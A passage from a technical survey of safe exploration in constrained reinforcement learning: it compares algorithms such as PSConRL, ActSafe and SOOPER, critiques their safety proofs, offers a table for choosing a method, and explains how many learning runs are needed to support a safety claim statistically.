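Dann and colleagues proposed a guarantee that covers both needs. A Uniform-PAC bound limits $N_\epsilon$ for every $\epsilon$ at once, so the agent's policies converge to the best one, and a bound of order $1/\epsilon^2$ also gives regret of order $\sqrt K$. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) extends this to CMDPs by also counting the episodes that overspend by more than $\epsilon$. Its algorithm adjusts a penalty on cost and needs no safe baseline, but it may overspend while it learns. It converged in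 a simple test where older penalty methods kept oscillating. The bound is far too large to use. With ten states, two actions, ten steps, a slack of 1 and $\epsilon = 1$, it allows about $10^{29}$ bad episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### Head-to-head tests

The bounds can't be used to rank the algorithms, so simulations on a shared problem are more informative. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms for an agent that acts in one long run. The paper's own algorithm, PSConRL, uses posterior sampling. It draws one transition model at random, with probability proportional to how plausible the model is given the data, and solves the ordinary linear program for that model. The other three are C-UCRL, UCRL-CMDP and ConRL, the last of which is optimistic about both reward and cost.

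The tests used three grid worlds. Two are Mars rover maps, where the agent may spend at most 20% of its steps on steep ground in the 4 by 4 map and 10% in the 8 by 8 map. In the third, called Box, the quick route pushes a box into a corner, where it stays. Each step with the box in a corner costs 1, and the limit is 0.6 per step. Provodin and colleagues averaged results over 100 runs on the smallest map and 30 on each of the others.

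PSConRL had the lowest regret, except on the smallest map, where ConRL matched it. Its constraint violation on the rover maps was comparable to C-UCRL's. In Box, ConRL and C-UCRL learned the safe route and kept to it, so their regret grew almost linearly, while PSConRL found the best mixture of the two routes.

These results are weak evidence about C-UCRL's safety, because Provodin and colleagues gave it estimated transition probabilities and a uniformly random policy instead of the known probabilities and safe baseline that its guarantee requires. They ran UCRL-CMDP only on the smallest map, because their version multiplied unknown shares of time by unknown probabilities and was too slow on the larger ones. The extended linear program of Efroni and colleagues avoids that product.

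PSConRL is not a safe exploration method either, because the agent acts at random whenever the sampled model has no solution within the budget. The theorem's $\sqrt T$ bound on the summed positive part of each step's cost minus the limit also fails on the smallest map. The best policy there spends 20% of its steps on steep ground and exceeds the limit by 0.8 on each, so its total grows by an average of 0.16 per step. The proof drops the positive part, so it supports only a bound on the signed sum.

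### Large and continuous problems

An agent that sees camera images can't count its visits to each state, because it hardly ever sees the same image twice. The usual substitute is to train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. The predictions tend to differ more where the agent has less data.

Mikael Henaff's Neural-E3 (2019) used this idea to extend E3 to continuous states. The agent explores by seeking situations where its models disagree, and exploits once they agree. Bossens and Bishop cite it as evidence that E3's approach is practical in continuous spaces, where it compared well with the deep reinforcement learning methods of the time. But Neural-E3 has no cost budget, so it supports the exploring half of E4 but does not test the escape.

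*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) starts from a set of policies known to be safe. A policy counts as safe only if its cost is within budget under every plausible model. The agent first explores for a fixed number of episodes, choosing whichever safe policy leads to the most uncertain predictions. As its model improves, it can show that more policies are safe. It then maximises reward within the enlarged set.

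The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent uses is within budget. It requires Gaussian noise and smooth dynamics with a known limit on their complexity. The number of exploring episodes required grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

As and colleagues tested a version close to the theory on a pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart. This version used Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an error estimate to each prediction. It incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration, while a version that planned with the average model was unsafe. For tasks with camera images, they replaced the Gaussian processes with an ensemble of neural networks. Over ten runs on each of three navigation tasks, the ensemble version exceeded the cost budget by much less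 than the three methods they compared it with, and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. However, each run began with 200,000 steps of data collection in which cost carried no penalty, so an operator would need a supervised site or a simulator for that phase.

**SOOPER.** The algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* needs one safe baseline, which can come from a simulator or from old data. During an episode the agent follows its new policy as long as

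$$C_{<t} + \gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

where $C_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far and $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action $a_t$ and following the baseline from then on. Otherwise the baseline takes over. The agent trains its new policy in a learned model, where each simulated run ends at the point of takeover and earns a cautious estimate of what the baseline would go on to collect. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the baseline whenever it can do better safely. ActSafe's theorem covers only the reward of the final policy, whereas SOOPER's also limits the total regret during learning.

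The takeover rule is almost the same as E4's rule for when to stop wandering, and it seems to have the same flaw, because $Q$ averages over the possible next states. In the earlier example with a near and a far state, even an agent with an accurate model would again go over budget. SOOPER's theorem assumes Gaussian noise rather than that example's two outcomes, but Gaussian noise can also move an agent into an unusually high-cost state. The theorem probably needs a further condition, or a rule based on the worst next state.

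SOOPER stayed within its limits on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the baseline. It matched or outperformed every other method that stayed within the limits. The researchers also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 decisions per second. Over five runs, the average cost stayed within the limit and the final reward was about twice the baseline's.

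Both safety proofs require the true dynamics to lie within the agent's error estimates at all times. For Gaussian processes, a theorem guarantees this if the dynamics are as smooth as the operator assumes. No such theorem covers an ensemble of neural networks, which can all agree on a wrong prediction. The safety and regret of the versions that handle images and the race car are therefore supported only by experiments. Neither method is for an agent without resets, a case that *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* lists as an open problem.

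### From circumstances to a method

The operator should first ask whether the agent needs to explore at all. Suppose the operator knows the costs, the environment doesn't change, and the next-state probabilities for each action are off by at most 0.001 in total. This error changes the cost of a ten-step episode by at most 0.05, so a policy planned for a budget of 2.95 meets the real budget of 3.

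If the model is less accurate than that, the choice depends mainly on resets and on whether a safe policy is available.

| Circumstances | Method | Result to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Resets, a baseline with ample slack, up to about 100 states | DOPE or DOPE+ | Every policy within budget, with high probability |
| Resets, a baseline with little slack, or rewards that keep changing | MA-OPS | The same, with less reward lost to the baseline |
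| Resets, no baseline, some overspending acceptable | OptCMDP or CV-OPS | A limit on total overspending |
| Resets, a baseline, images or continuous states | SOOPER | Safety that only tests can establish |
| No resets, known transitions, a baseline that tries every action | C-UCRL | Long-run average cost within budget |
| No resets, unknown transitions, a short way back and a cheap way to wait | E4's cycle, with a practical threshold for known states | Safety that depends on the expert's assumptions |
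| No safe policy and no tolerance for overspending, or possible traps | No unsupervised exploration | The operator has to find a baseline or provide human help first |

CV-OPS, a 2025 relative of S-OPS, finds its own baseline. According to Zuo and Stradi, its total positive violation is of order $1/\rho^4$, where $\rho$ is the largest slack any policy has. Ignoring other factors, this bound is 16 for $\rho = 0.5$ and 10,000 for $\rho = 0.1$. OptCMDP's bound is of order $\sqrt K$ after $K$ episodes, or 1,000 after a million, at which point CV-OPS has the smaller bound if $\rho$ is above about 0.18.

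The limit of 100 states in the first row comes from planning. With 100 states, two actions and ten steps, DOPE's linear program has 200,000 variables. If the operator knows that each action can lead to only five next states, the program for 1,000 states shrinks from 20 million variables to 100,000.

A different approach suits problems where particular states are dangerous, rather than the accumulated cost. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) lets the agent enter only states it has certified as safe, using measurements taken nearby. Exploration ends within a number of steps proportional to the number of states. In a simulated grid, the method expanded the set of certified states faster than an earlier algorithm and with much less computation.

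None of the methods in the table accounts for wear or drift. Handling them calls for the fixed uncertainty sets described earlier, for both the baseline and each new policy.

### Testing a safety claim

A test has to cover every policy the agent used, because most overspending happens early. In the two-action problem, the optimistic agent's policy looks nearly perfect after a million plays, but by then the agent has overspent by about 2,700.

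The tester should therefore save each policy before the agent runs it. In a simulator with known probabilities and few states, the tester can compute each saved policy's expected cost exactly by working backwards from the last step. Bura and colleagues evaluated DOPE by computing every policy's expected cost under the true model and adding up the amounts over budget. This total averaged zero over 20 runs. Since the amounts can't be negative, no policy in any of those runs had an expected cost over budget. Averaging the costs instead can hide a run that went over budget, because runs under budget offset it.

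S-OPS passes such a test if its random mixture of a candidate and the baseline is within budget on average. The tester should also report the candidate's own cost, because an operator may not want any episode with an expected cost of 4 when the budget is 3.

In larger problems the tester has to estimate each policy's cost by freezing the policy and running it for many episodes. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* uses 128 episodes per estimate. For the best policy in the ten-step version of the two-action problem, the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 1.45, so an average over 128 episodes has a standard error of 0.13. The tester can be 95% confident that a single policy overspends only if its estimate is over budget by at least about 0.21. When many policies are tested, some will look unsafe by chance. If 1,000 policies all have a true average cost of exactly 3, the highest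 estimate will be about 3.4. The tester can measure the policies that look unsafe again with fresh episodes.

E4 needs a different test, because its guarantee covers the future cost from every state the agent reaches, including the effects of further learning. At each moment being checked, the tester has to save both the agent's memory and the simulator's state, then run many continuations from there. With $\gamma = 0.98$ and costs of at most 1 per step, stopping each continuation after 196 steps omits at most 1 unit of discounted cost. Checking 1,000 moments with 128 continuations each takes about 25 million simulator steps for one learning run.

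The failure probability $\delta$ applies to whole learning runs, so the tester has to repeat those too. A hundred thousand clean episodes from one run still count as one run, because the same early data influenced all the later policies. A run fails if any of its policies exceeded the budget. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that $n$ clean runs leave plausible at 95% confidence:

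| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Supporting a failure rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean runs. DOPE's 20 runs are consistent with its theorem but can't confirm a 5% failure rate. Even if all five of the race car's runs were clean, a failure rate of 45% would still be plausible. These figures hold only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. If the plan allows one failure, supporting the same 1% limit takes about 473 runs.

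These figures apply only to the environment tested and to an agent deployed with the same settings. A theorem covers every environment that meets its assumptions, so tests should include difficult ones, such as those with an action whose cost is barely over the limit, a rare accident, or a state that takes unusually long to return from. The tester can also draw a new environment for each run from a range that reflects the intended use. The 1% is then an average over that range. The results should include how much reward the agent gained over its baseline, because an agent that never leaves its baseline will pass every safety test.
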